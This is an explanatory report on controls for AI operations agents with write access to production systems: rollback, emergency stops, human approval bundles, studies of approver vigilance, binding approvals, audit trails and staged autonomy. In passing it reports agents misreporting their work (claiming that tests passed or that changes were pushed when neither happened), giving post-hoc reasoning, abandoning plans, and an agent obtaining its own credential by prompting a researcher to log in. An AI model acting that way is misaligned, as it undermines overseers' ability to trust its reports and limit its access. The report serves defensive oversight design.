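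Adding more models did not improve safety. When the assumptions held, one Claude Sonnet with all the data was as safe as five models, and it completed 43 of 45 repairs, while the groups of five completed all 45. When an assumption was broken, runs with the single model ended in an unsafe change 11 times out of 25, and runs with five copies of it did so 20 times out of 25. A company that wants safer decisions about its database should add another independent measurement before adding another model to read the existing one.

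## Stopping an agent and undoing its changes

Some bad changes will get past any set of checks, so a company should know how to reverse a change before it lets an agent make it. *Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) divides repairs into four classes by what a gateway can do when a repair fails.

| Class | Meaning | Kubernetes example | What the undo can't restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restartable | The gateway can safely run it again | Restart a pod | Whatever the old process held in memory |
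| Reversible | The gateway can work out the opposite action itself | Add two pods, then remove two | Requests that failed in between |
| Compensatable | Someone must supply the undo step in advance | Drain a node, then reopen it | The old layout, because evicted pods stay on other nodes |
| Irreversible | No undo exists | Delete a storage claim along with its disk | The data, unless a backup exists |

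Bindschaedler's gateway blocks irreversible actions unless an operator authorises one by a separate route.

An action's class doesn't indicate how much harm it can do before it is undone. Bindschaedler tested agents limited to seven actions, none of them irreversible, and counted harm when errors or delays got more than 10% worse for over 30 seconds. These agents did harm in 24 of 100 simulated incidents, while agents with unrestricted tools did harm in 77. On a live demonstration application, the restricted agents did harm in none of 30 incidents, and the unrestricted agents did harm in 27. But under this definition, a complete outage that the gateway reversed after 25 seconds would not have counted as harm.

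The effects of a restart are easy to underestimate. In Alibaba's records of requests between its services, Bindschaedler found that restarting one service would typically affect eight, and in the extreme case 177. A restart can also make a fault permanent. *The Lazy Pod That Lies* (2026) describes a pod that couldn't read some of its files because a cache on its node was full. Freeing space in the cache fixed the problem, but restarting the program that supplied the files left the pod unable to read them for as long as it existed, and Kubernetes still reported the pod as running. This was a single trial, but many engineers would first try restarting a misbehaving program.

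The same action can also belong to different classes in different companies. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring a system exactly: someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. Deciding whether an action meets these conditions takes judgment. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 MCP tools. One of them later reviewed 148 of these ratings with an AI assistant. He agreed with 75 and rated 67 of the tools more severely. A company should rate its own agent's actions and choose the more severe class when in doubt.

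### Undoing any repair that makes things worse

Stratus, the research agent that did well on SREGym, decides for itself when to undo. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, call its safety rule "transactional no-regression". The rule depends on a severity score:

severity = w₁ × active alerts + w₂ × missed service targets + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights are positive numbers that the operator chooses, and a total outage has infinite severity. Stratus makes repairs in batches of up to 20 commands. It records the system's state before the first command and, after the last, compares the severity with what it was at the start. If severity has increased, an undo agent restores the recorded state; otherwise, Stratus keeps the changes.

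In one of the paper's examples, severity rises from 12 to 18 while the agent empties a node, then falls to 9, so the change stays. In another, the agent installs a bad program version, severity rises from 15 to 30, and undoing the installation returns it to 15.

The formal guarantee is that if severity is *b* when Stratus detects the failure, every state *s* outside a batch satisfies severity(*s*) ≤ *b*. The proof goes step by step. Severity starts at *b*, reading changes nothing, a batch that Stratus keeps can't have raised severity, and a batch that it undoes ends where it began. This requires three assumptions:

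- only one agent changes the system at a time
- the undo restores the recorded state exactly
- every batch has a limited length

Stratus enforces the first with a lock. For the second, it saves the old version of each object before changing it and restores the saved versions in reverse order. It rejects some commands that it couldn't undo, such as deleting a namespace, and moves files to a backup volume instead of deleting them. Chen and colleagues concede that perfect undo remains difficult when a change affects an application's own data or outside systems.

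The guarantee is weaker than its name suggests. It covers only the states between batches, but customers also experience the states within them, including the one with a severity of 30. The proof also treats the system as unchanged while agents are only reading, so a traffic surge or a second fault can push severity above *b* even if all three assumptions hold. Because severity counts only visible problems, Stratus would keep a change that silently corrupted data.

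### Evidence that undo helps repairs

Chen and colleagues tested Stratus with GPT-4o on two older benchmarks, and then removed parts of it.

| Version | Repaired in AIOpsLab (13 problems) | Repaired in ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| Retries without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| Retries with undo | 69.2% | 50.0% |

The evidence that undo helps is a difference of six problems in one small benchmark, AIOpsLab. Agents that undid a failed repair before retrying solved seven more problems than with a single attempt, while agents that retried without undoing it solved one more. In ITBench, undo made no difference, largely because restarting pods was often enough to pass.

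Clark and colleagues, some of whom also built Stratus, credited undo for the agent's high repair rate on SREGym but didn't test the agent with undo switched off. When they added noise to the cluster, Stratus's repair rate with Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 61.1%. Claude Code, which used the same model without Stratus's undo mechanism, had a repair rate of 76.3% with noise. Undo probably helps an agent recover from a wrong guess, but how much is uncertain. None of these experiments measured what users would have experienced during the failed attempts.

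### A scaling change that makes things worse

Suppose a shop's `checkout` service has 10 pods and has become slow. The agent concludes that the service needs more capacity and asks to scale it to 20 pods. Each pod opens 20 connections to a database that accepts only 300, so the current 10 pods use 200 connections, but 20 pods would need 400.

| Time | What happens | Pods | Connections needed | Slowest 1% of requests |
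|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The gateway records the pod count and the service's health | 10 | 200 | 0.9 seconds |
| 14:01 | The agent scales up | 20 | 400 | Rising |
| 14:04 | The health check fails, and the gateway orders a return to 10 pods | 20 | 400 | 4 seconds |
| 14:06 | The gateway confirms that the change is gone | 10 | 200 | 0.9 seconds |

If all of Stratus's weights are 1, one alert and one missed target at 14:00 give a severity of 2. Three alerts and two missed targets at 14:04 raise it to 5, so the rule requires an undo. If the service receives 50 requests a second and a fifth of them fail between 14:01 and 14:04, 1,800 requests fail before the undo.

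The original slowness also remains. If a faulty new version caused it, as in one of Habibi and Leon-Garcia's tests, the agent should have restored the old version instead of adding pods.

### What can break the undo

This undo worked because nothing else changed `checkout` in the meantime. If an engineer had raised the count to 30 at 14:03 because a sale was starting, restoring the recorded count would have left 10 pods, and removing the 10 pods the agent had added would have left 20. Either way, the gateway would have overridden the engineer. The gateway should undo the change only if the count is still 20, which `kubectl scale` can check with its `--current-replicas` option. Otherwise, it should call a person. Stratus's lock wouldn't prevent this conflict, because it applies only to Stratus's own agents.

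Waghmare and Sufi tested the same problem with text files. Restoring a saved copy erased whatever another writer had added since it was saved. Merging the versions preserved both sets of edits when they were in separate paragraphs, but overlapping edits still needed a decision.

An autoscaler also sets the number of pods, and the standard Kubernetes autoscaler recalculates it every 15 seconds by default. If it also calculates that `checkout` needs 20 pods, it will soon reverse the gateway's undo. For a service with an autoscaler, the gateway should change and restore the autoscaler's limits instead of the pod count.

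Undoing a change can also fail when the change includes a data migration. Suppose version 41 of `checkout` moves customers' addresses to a new database column and deletes the old one. Returning to version 40 restores the deployment exactly, but that version needs the deleted column. Restoring a database snapshot brings the column back but loses every order placed since the snapshot. Waghmare and Sufi produced this kind of loss on a small scale when they undid the creation of a table by dropping it, which also deleted a row that another writer had added. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a check that compared only those two states would have passed. A safer migration adds the new column first and keeps the old one up to date until nobody needs to return to the old version.

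Even without a migration, a rollback can remove good changes along with the bad one. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that these may include security fixes when dozens of changes have followed the last good version. They recommend switches that turn off one piece of code at a time.

A company can't recall a message that a customer has already read. It can send a correction, as in *Task-State Governance* (2026), where a cancellation message follows a mistaken notification, but the customer may have acted on the first message. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds an agent's outgoing messages until it has checked the whole task. This works for messages that the agent sends itself, but it doesn't help if the agent restarts a mail program that then resends 400 order confirmations.

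Undoing a change does not always restore the service. In one SREGym problem, a hotel booking application times out internal requests after 50 milliseconds and retries each up to 30 times. A brief shortage of processor time makes requests time out, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the shortage ends. An agent's change could trigger the same kind of collapse, and engineers would then have to cut traffic or retries as well as reverse the change.

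### Limits that don't depend on the agent's judgment

Undo works best when there is little to undo. The gateway can enforce the limits below without knowing why the agent wants a change.

A cap might allow four changes an hour to any one service. It should count changes by service rather than by agent, or two agents could make eight. It should also limit the combined size of the changes, for example to 20% of a service's pods per hour, because four permitted changes can add up to a large one. Undos should be exempt, or an agent could use up the allowance and leave the gateway unable to reverse the last change.

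The gateway can also make each change in small steps and check the service's health after every step. If it had taken `checkout` from 10 pods to 12, the service would have needed 240 connections and stayed just as slow. The agent would have learned that extra pods didn't help without customers noticing the change. Passing one check doesn't prove that the next step is safe, because the trouble in this example starts only at the 16th pod. The gateway also has to wait for each step to take effect before checking the service.

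A circuit breaker stops an agent from repeatedly attempting repairs. It might revoke the agent's write access to a service and call an engineer after two failed repairs, or when the same alert returns within half an hour. Stratus allows nine retries, and it used at least five in over 30% of the AIOpsLab problems. That is reasonable on a disposable cluster, but in production each retry could affect customers. Google requires circuit breakers and rate limits specific to agents, as well as a way for people to interrupt any action an agent takes.

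### The emergency stop

Google's gateway has controls that Papapanagiotou and colleagues call a "Red Button". Engineers can use them to instantly pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw all agents' permission to act without approval. The gateway tracks long-running actions so that it can find and pause them. Google doesn't report how often engineers have used these controls or how long the controls take to work.

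A change can continue after the agent that started it is stopped. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026), blocking a tool call is enough before it leaves the agent's system, but afterwards someone has to compensate for its effects. In Kubernetes, for example, if an engineer shuts down the agent while a deployment is replacing 300 pods, the controllers keep replacing them unless someone pauses the rollout.

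A pause can also leave an action half done. For example, an interrupted drain leaves a node partly empty and closed to new pods. The gateway therefore needs a safe stopping point for each type of action and a log of completed steps. Bindschaedler's gateway keeps such a log and uses it after a crash to finish or reverse any action that was in progress.

Revoking the agent's permission is the more dependable half of an emergency stop. Removing a Kubernetes role binding blocks the account's next request, but temporary cloud credentials may keep working until they expire unless someone adds a rule that denies them. If the gateway uses the same account to make and undo changes, revoking that account also prevents the undo, so the company should give undos a separate account that the agent can't use. The stop control shouldn't depend on the agent, its vendor or the failing cluster.

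### Drills to complete before granting write access

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends making rollback a tested procedure rather than an informal instruction. Buyers shouldn't assume a product includes one. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

The company should start with a timed restore. The backups should be in a separate account, and a tester should try to delete them with the agent's credentials and confirm that the attempt fails. An engineer then rebuilds the database from the backup on empty machines and records the time from the simulated deletion until the service answers customers again. At 100 megabytes a second, copying 500 gigabytes takes 83 minutes, and the database can't start until the copy finishes. The engineer should also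 measure how much recent data is missing. A drill like this would have shown the founder of PocketOS how old his newest backup was.

For the revocation drill, an agent makes a long series of harmless changes in a copy of production, and an engineer who wasn't expecting the drill has to stop it. The company should record when the API server accepted the agent's last request and when the system stopped changing, which may be much later. An agent that makes a change every two seconds can make 150 in the five minutes it might take to find the right person and command. Even a fast stop would have come too late at PocketOS, where the deletion took seconds. Only withholding the permission or delaying the deletion can prevent damage that quick.

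Rollback tests should run at peak traffic and cover every type of change the agent may make. Bindschaedler's live tests ran at about 30 requests a second, which is too few to show how a busy service performs when it loses pods during an undo. The tester should let each change do some damage, reverse the change, and count failed requests until the service recovers. Some runs should include an active autoscaler and someone else editing the same object.

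The tester also has to check that the whole system, not just the changed setting, has returned to its earlier state. When Chen, Dong and colleagues reversed failed agent tasks with Git's ordinary restore command, 73 differences typically remained in the files, and the interrupted work could not resume in any of 15 trials. If a type of change fails its rollback test, the company should treat it as irreversible and keep it off the agent's list of permitted actions until the undo works.

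## Human approval and inspection of evidence

Undoing a bad change doesn't help customers whose orders have already failed, so many companies have an engineer approve each change before it runs. The engineer can catch a mistake only if the request contains enough information to reveal it.

### A poor request and a good one

An evidence bundle is the information an approver sees about a proposed change. Suppose a company released version 41 of its `checkout` service at 14:02, orders began to fail, and an agent proposes rolling back to version 40. The agent could request approval in either of these ways.

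| | Poor request | Good request |
|---|---|---|
| Change and target | `kubectl rollout undo deployment/checkout` | Production cluster, namespace `shop`, deployment `checkout`: version 41 becomes 40 |
| Observations | "Errors are high since the release" | Failed orders rose from 0.2% to 18% between 14:04 and 14:09 (links to the graph and the query, run at 14:11) |
| Alternatives ruled out | None | Database and payment provider both responding normally at 14:10 (links) |
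| Dry run | None | Accepted at 14:12; only the version changes |
| Predicted effect | "This should fix it" | Failures below 1% by 14:20; otherwise the agent stops and calls an engineer |
| Undo plan | None | Return to version 41, which takes about four minutes |
| Unknown | None | Whether version 41 changed the database, because the agent can't read the migration records |

The command in the poor request returns the deployment to whatever template came before the current one, so it is less precise than it looks. If a colleague raised the memory limit at 14:08, the command will reverse that edit and leave version 41 running.

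The last row matters most because the rollback will make the outage worse if version 41 deleted a database column that version 40 needs. The good request gives the approver a reason to call the database team before approving the rollback.

Approval prompts often give too little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in production show a raw command on one line. Such a command may not show what will run, since anyone who approves `python3 setup.py` approves whatever code that file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the reports it examined. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action.

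The gateway, not the agent, should fill in as much of the bundle as it can, including the target, the dry-run result and a fresh copy of each measurement. In Narasimha's design, the approver sees the requester, the reason, the exact arguments and a comparison from the dry run. Google's AI Alert links each finding to its source data.

The bundle should include the queries as well as their results. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), which tests how agents diagnose cloud faults, reports that a valid but badly specified query can produce misleading evidence. Agents also sometimes dismissed missing logs from a failed component as a lack of evidence, when their absence was a clue. An approver therefore also needs to see searches that found nothing.

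### Why the agent's own account is not enough

Coding agents usually write a summary when they finish a job. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with the logs of real coding sessions drawn from a collection of 5,851. The median session had 59 actions, and the median summary made four claims. On average, a summary mentioned about one action in eleven.

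A summary of an agent's log has to leave some things out, but false claims are more worrying. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files, not run them. Another reported pushing its changes to a shared repository, but the log contained no push. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36. They had picked the claims to cover different categories, so this is not an overall error rate.

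Summaries also resembled the original plan more closely when the agent had departed from it. An approver deciding on the next step of a repair may therefore be reading what the agent meant to do in the previous step rather than what it did.

A wrong explanation can also be more convincing because part of it is right. In an example from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a model correctly identified file uploads as the affected function, but attributed the problem to a generic fault in a "backend service, API, or database". The real cause was a configuration change in a load balancer. An approver who recognised the symptom might have accepted the wrong cause.

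#### Whether written reasoning shows why an agent acted

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and some products display it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues treat the displayed reasoning of Google's AI Operator and a separate record of its actions as part of what makes its decisions auditable.

A model's written reasoning is often unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect what led to the answer. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which biased prompts led models to give plausible but unfaithful reasoning, and concludes that audits based on such reasoning are unsound. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) adds that an agent's plans and its reasons for using a tool may also be justifications made up afterwards. For example, an operations agent might restart a service because a stored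 note recommended it, then cite a graph of memory use that played no part in the choice.

Evidence that written reasoning is faithful with one model or prompt may not carry over to another. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that faithfulness depends on how a cue about someone's preference reaches the model. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies open-weight models whose thinking and final answers diverge. However, Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at the evaluation group METR argued in 2025 that written reasoning may be highly informative even when it is "unfaithful". An engineer can use the reasoning to decide what to check, but should approve the change based on evidence from other sources.

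Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a stricter approach, in which a second model approves actions in Claude Code. This checker sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's prose, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. Adding the prose and the tools' output made the checker worse at catching real cases of overreach. Human reviewers need some explanation to understand a request, but it would be sensible to show them the facts before the agent's theory.

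### What a 93% approval rate shows

By default, Claude Code asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these prompts and described approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

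A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because most requests may be fine. If one request in 100 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests, only slightly fewer than the 100% approved by someone who never reads them. Claude Code's users also rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, so they weren't approving everything by reflex, although people may reject a plan only because they want a different design.

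The approval rate isn't evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

A better test is to plant a known harmful request and count how many people catch it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The share who blocked it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

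The testers were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic was defending its decision to replace most prompts with the checker. Some of the decline may also have occurred because faster, less careful testers were more likely to reach 50 prompts. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands that were meant to be obvious. Engineers who approve two or three production changes a day may do much better, but a company shouldn't assume so.

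Frequent approval prompts also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks disabled. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* identified automatic approval as a factor in 80 reports.

### Controlled studies of reviewers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it independently. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked on Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks missed. The participants had been told that these checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks.

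Participants missed the defect in 43 tasks, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Time spent was a better guide to whether they had fixed the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes when they fixed it and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Programming skill also helped, but experience with AI agents did not.

Participants were more careful after a visible failure, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after the failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, a company shouldn't rely on its last outage to keep approvers alert.

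In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The survey can't explain why, but it doesn't support relying on warnings about incidents alone.

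Reducing the number of prompts may not help people block actions that exceed an agent's instructions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions. People who decided on every action blocked about 60% of those seven. Another group first set standing rules for kinds of action, such as spending or deleting, which cut the average number of prompts to 10.9. This group's block rate was about 20 percentage points lower. Most of the group's rules only told the assistant to ask, and when it asked about an overreaching action, people approved 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action.

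Fatigue doesn't easily explain this, since the group with fewer prompts approved more. Setting the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The two groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan assigned some later participants directly to the rules group.

The evidence on better displays is also discouraging. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people who tried it found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer. In the researchers' studies, people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process seemed reasonable.

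These were small studies of web tasks, and engineers who know their own systems may make better use of an evidence bundle. One incident supports having the gateway check facts itself. An agent logged that it had added three items to a shopping cart, and the participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two of them.

### How many harmful changes get through

The number of harmful changes that an approver lets through in a year is

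harmful changes approved = N × h × (1 − d)

where N is the number of requests, h is the share that are harmful and d is the share of harmful requests that the approver catches.

Suppose an agent proposes 5,000 changes a year, of which 50 are harmful. Approvers see only the command, spend ten seconds on each change, and catch 20% of the harmful ones. The company considers sending approvers only the 500 riskiest changes, which include 40 of the 50 harmful ones, and letting the rest run under automatic rules. It also considers giving approvers a full evidence bundle for each change they review, which takes ten minutes to check and raises the catch rate to 60%.

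| What approvers receive | Harmful changes approved | Harmful changes run without review | Total | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000, bare command | 40 | 0 | 40 | 14 |
| Riskiest 500, bare command | 32 | 10 | 42 | 1.4 |
| Riskiest 500, full bundle | 16 | 10 | 26 | 83 |
| All 5,000, full bundle | 20 | 0 | 20 | 833 |

Sending approvers fewer requests saves time but makes the result slightly worse unless they also get better at catching harm. In this example, they have to catch more than 25% of the harmful requests they see for the company to benefit. Checking every request thoroughly gives the lowest total, but would take about half an engineer's working year, and nobody is likely to stay that careful for 5,000 requests.

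All of these rates are assumptions. The 60% is close to what people achieved in Yan's study when they decided on every action, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results suggest that better documentation may not raise the rate that far. A company can measure its own rate by occasionally planting a harmful request that the gateway will block even if the approver accepts it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends evaluating oversight by what people detect, how well they intervene, how long they take and whether the system recovers, rather than by whether there is an approval button.

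Even 26 harmful changes a year would be too many if one of them could delete customer data, so the company should still withhold that permission.

### Whether every change needs a person

Microsoft argues that engineers who must approve every step are still running the system "one click at a time", with a new interface but as much work as before. It hopes its risk scoring will reduce the number of actions that need human approval. Google makes a similar argument about code. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect line-by-line review to become rubber-stamping as AI writes more code, and want engineers to review designs and policies instead.

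Others hold that a person must approve changes to production. Narasimha's design forbids some direct changes to production and requires approval for all others. Anthropic has published evidence that its automatic checker outperformed people, but it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The checker missed 17% of a small set of real overreaching actions, often because it detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. A named approver can also know things that no monitoring system records, such as a sale that starts in ten minutes.

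The disagreement is mostly about routine repairs, since Microsoft also wants human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences. Both positions face a harder problem, which is that reviewers may be out of practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that oversight matters most in rare events that demand skill and familiarity, and that automation leaves people least prepared for these events. An engineer who hasn't repaired the database in a year may be unable to judge an agent's proposed repair. The paper suggests a second reviewer for consequential actions, and regular practice would probably help too.

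Approving a whole plan instead of each step is a possible compromise. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they often began oversight before the agent acted, by setting limits and planning with it. The high rejection rate for Claude Code's plans also suggests that people engage with them. But agents don't always follow their plans. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, agents abandoned an average of 28% of the steps they announced, so even after a plan is approved, each change that carries it out still needs a check.

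### Tying an approval to one action

A binding approval permits one exact action for a limited time. When an engineer approves the rollback of `checkout`, the agent should not be able to use that approval to roll back `payments`, or to roll back `checkout` again the next day.

Narasimha's gateway holds the request and computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the tool's name and arguments. The approval expires and applies only to that fingerprint. Before running the change, the gateway can recompute the fingerprint and compare the two. If the agent has changed version 40 to version 39 in the meantime, the fingerprints differ and the gateway refuses the request.

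The same command, such as `kubectl rollout undo`, can have different effects at 14:05 and 14:15, so the fingerprint should cover the state of the target as well as the text of the command. That state includes, for example, the counter that Kubernetes increases whenever someone edits a deployment's specification. If the command runs a script, the fingerprint should also cover the script's contents.

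Each approval should also work only once. Otherwise, an agent with ten minutes left on an approval to restart a service could restart it repeatedly. For the same reason, approval requests for production changes shouldn't include a "don't ask again" button.

How long an approval should last depends on how fast the evidence goes out of date. Ten minutes might suit a rollback during an incident, while approval for a planned change to a storage setting could last until evening. If approvals expire too soon, engineers have to approve the same change repeatedly, which encourages them to approve it without reading.

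The approver needs to sign in under their own name, on a system the agent can't operate. A Microsoft agent obtained its own credential by prompting a researcher to complete a login. Someone used to confirming an agent's requests may confirm one that gives the agent more power.

### A record that an outsider can check

After an incident, someone who wasn't there should be able to reconstruct each change from the record alone. Narasimha lists the lack of such a record as a threat in its own right, because without one nobody can tie an action to the person who requested or approved it. The remedy is a single trace that uses a shared identifier to link every step from the original alert to the API server's log entry. For the `checkout` rollback, the trace would contain the following:

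| Question | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Who asked? | The alert or person that started the agent, and the agent's identity and exact version |
| What did the approver see? | A saved copy of the whole evidence bundle |
| Who approved, and how? | The person's name, and the times they opened and approved the request |
| What exactly did they approve? | The full arguments, the fingerprint and the expiry time |
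| What happened? | The API server's log entry, and the failure rate before and after |

Links to dashboards aren't enough for the second row, because the data behind them expires. The two times in the third row show whether the approver had time to read the bundle. An engineer who regularly approves requests after three seconds is probably not reading it, and the approval rate alone would not reveal this.

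The agent's written reasoning is also worth keeping because it may show where an investigation went wrong, but the record should present it as text the agent wrote, not as the cause of the action. Google requires a complete record of each agent's actions that nobody can alter. Microsoft also asks what data an action carried and whose authority it ran under.

Kubernetes logs only what its audit policy specifies. At the "metadata" level, the log records that an account changed `checkout` but not which version it installed. A company also needs to log the content of the agent's write requests, and should restrict who can read those entries because they may contain passwords.

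The auditor should begin with the API server's log, because the list of approvals doesn't include changes that nobody approved. For each change made under the gateway's account, the auditor looks for a matching approval or the automatic rule that allowed it. If there is neither, the gateway has a fault or someone else is using its credentials.

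## Granting and withdrawing write access in stages

After testing an agent and building controls around it, a company has to decide which changes the agent may make first and when it may make them without asking. Google has published the most detailed scale for this decision.

### Google's five levels

Papapanagiotou and colleagues rate agents from L0 to L4 by how much of an incident they handle without a person. Software monitors the service at every level.

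| Level | Finds the cause | Approves the change | Makes the change | Plans several steps | What Google requires first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Person | Person | Person | Person | – |
| L1, assisted | Software | Person | Person | Person | Investigation tools that engineers use |
| L2, partial | Software | Person | Software | Person | Confidence in the agent's proposals, and a safe way to carry them out |
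| L3, high | Software | Software | Software | Person | High precision and reliability, and strong safety controls |
| L4, full | Software | Software | Software | Software | Ability to manage a complex incident from start to finish |

The step from L2 to L3 matters most, because after it nobody reviews a change before it runs. Google takes this step only for specific, well-defined scenarios, and only after the agent has a sustained, statistically significant record of success on expert-verified cases. Google hasn't published its passing thresholds, so another company can copy the order of the levels but must set its own thresholds.

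The step from L0 to L1 needs tests too, because even a read-only agent can expose passwords and customer data. Google says this step often depends only on having the tools and using them, which is too low a requirement.

The line between L3 and L4 is also unclear. Google's definition of L4 includes trying a different repair when the first one fails. But AI Operator, which Google rates at L2 and L3, looks for another repair if the alert is still on.

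### Where Google and Microsoft draw the line

AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations, where an engineer must accept its proposal, and at L3 for minor incidents, where it acts alone. Microsoft says that outside its Autonomous mode, Azure SRE Agent reads freely, waits for approval before every write, and can't delete anything.

Whether an agent can act without human approval depends mainly on the incident at Google and on the type of operation at Microsoft. If one stateless pod needs a restart during a minor incident at 3 a.m., Google's AI Operator could restart it at once, while Microsoft's agent would wait until someone was awake to approve it.

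Both boundaries have a weakness. An agent could respond to a minor incident with a risky repair, such as restarting a database that 30 services use because one page is slow. Google relies on its gateway's risk score to catch such cases, but it hasn't published how it separates minor incidents from critical ones. Microsoft acknowledges that its rule treats every change the same way.

Most companies should start with Microsoft's boundary, because they can test it without first building a reliable risk score. They can then make exceptions for individual actions as evidence accumulates.

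Narasimha also varies the boundary by environment. In development, the agent makes changes freely but needs approval to delete. In staging, it makes changes and notifies someone. In production, it needs approval for every direct change and can't delete workloads. It may open pull requests in any environment, because a person merges them.

This arrangement lets an agent build a record where mistakes do little harm. Narasimha's sample gateway policy doesn't implement it, because the policy allows restarts and scaling only in namespaces whose names begin with "prod-" and would refuse them in development. This errs on the side of safety, but the agent would have nowhere to practise those actions before production.

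### How much benefit comes before write access

The best published figures for time saved are Google's, with cuts of 10% from AI-written hypotheses and about 44% from investigation dashboards. These tools don't let an agent change production.

Google measured its own tools on different sets of incidents, so the two figures can't be added together, and they don't show that dashboards help four times as much as hypotheses. The dashboards draw on more than 100 troubleshooting programs written by Google's product teams, which few companies could match. They also let engineers start a repair directly from a playbook, so part of the time saved may come from faster repairs rather than better information.

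Google has a third tool, Detectr, that searches support tickets, forums and social media for signs of an outage. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say its earlier warnings have reduced the impact of outages on customers by hundreds of hours in total.

They give no comparable figure for AI Operator, so we don't know how much time write access saves. A rough calculation suggests where it could help. Suppose an engineer takes five minutes to respond by day and 20 at night, then 35 minutes to find the cause and five to choose and make the repair, which needs another 15 minutes to take effect. An agent finds the cause in five minutes, while the engineer is still on the way.

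| Who handles the incident | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Engineer with a read-only agent | 25 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Agent acting alone | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |

In this example, the read-only agent saves 35 minutes at any hour. Letting it act alone saves another five minutes by day and 20 at night. These savings depend on the agent being right, and a wrong repair could easily waste more than 20 minutes. The best candidates for unattended write access are therefore simple repairs that people are often woken up to make.

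### Requirements for each stage

Andrew Lee of NeuBird, which sells an operations agent, also recommends starting small. In KubeFM's *Trusting AI Agents in Production* (2026), he argues for "earned autonomy", in which an agent first proves reliable on narrow, repeatable tasks. He says that the technology for a fully autonomous system exists but that companies are still learning to use it safely.

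The table turns this idea into requirements that a reviewer can check. Its thresholds are illustrative, because none of the frameworks above sets any.

| Stage | Claim | Evidence required | Who inspects it | What ends the permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | The agent can't change production, read stored passwords or send data to unapproved addresses | A full list of permissions, and a tester's failed attempts to do each of these | Security team | A successful write, a leaked password or an unreviewed new tool |
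| Propose | At least 80% of proposals name the right action, target and settings | Replayed incidents and shadow running, including false alarms | Service owner, and someone who didn't build the agent | Fewer than 80% correct in the last 50 proposals |
| Act with approval | No change runs without approval of that exact change, and the company can undo it | Failed attempts to bypass approval, rollback tests, and results from planted harmful requests | Service owner and an independent tester | An unapproved change, a failed undo, or approvers who miss planted requests |
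| Act alone within limits | This action on this target does harm less than 1% of the time, at a cost the company has agreed to bear | 300 varied trials without harm, the record from the approval stage, and a timed revocation drill | Independent reviewer, then the service owner, who signs | One harmful action, a failed repair, a change to the agent or target, or six months without a new review |

An agent doesn't have to go through all four stages. A company may reasonably decide that an agent should only ever propose changes to its payment system.

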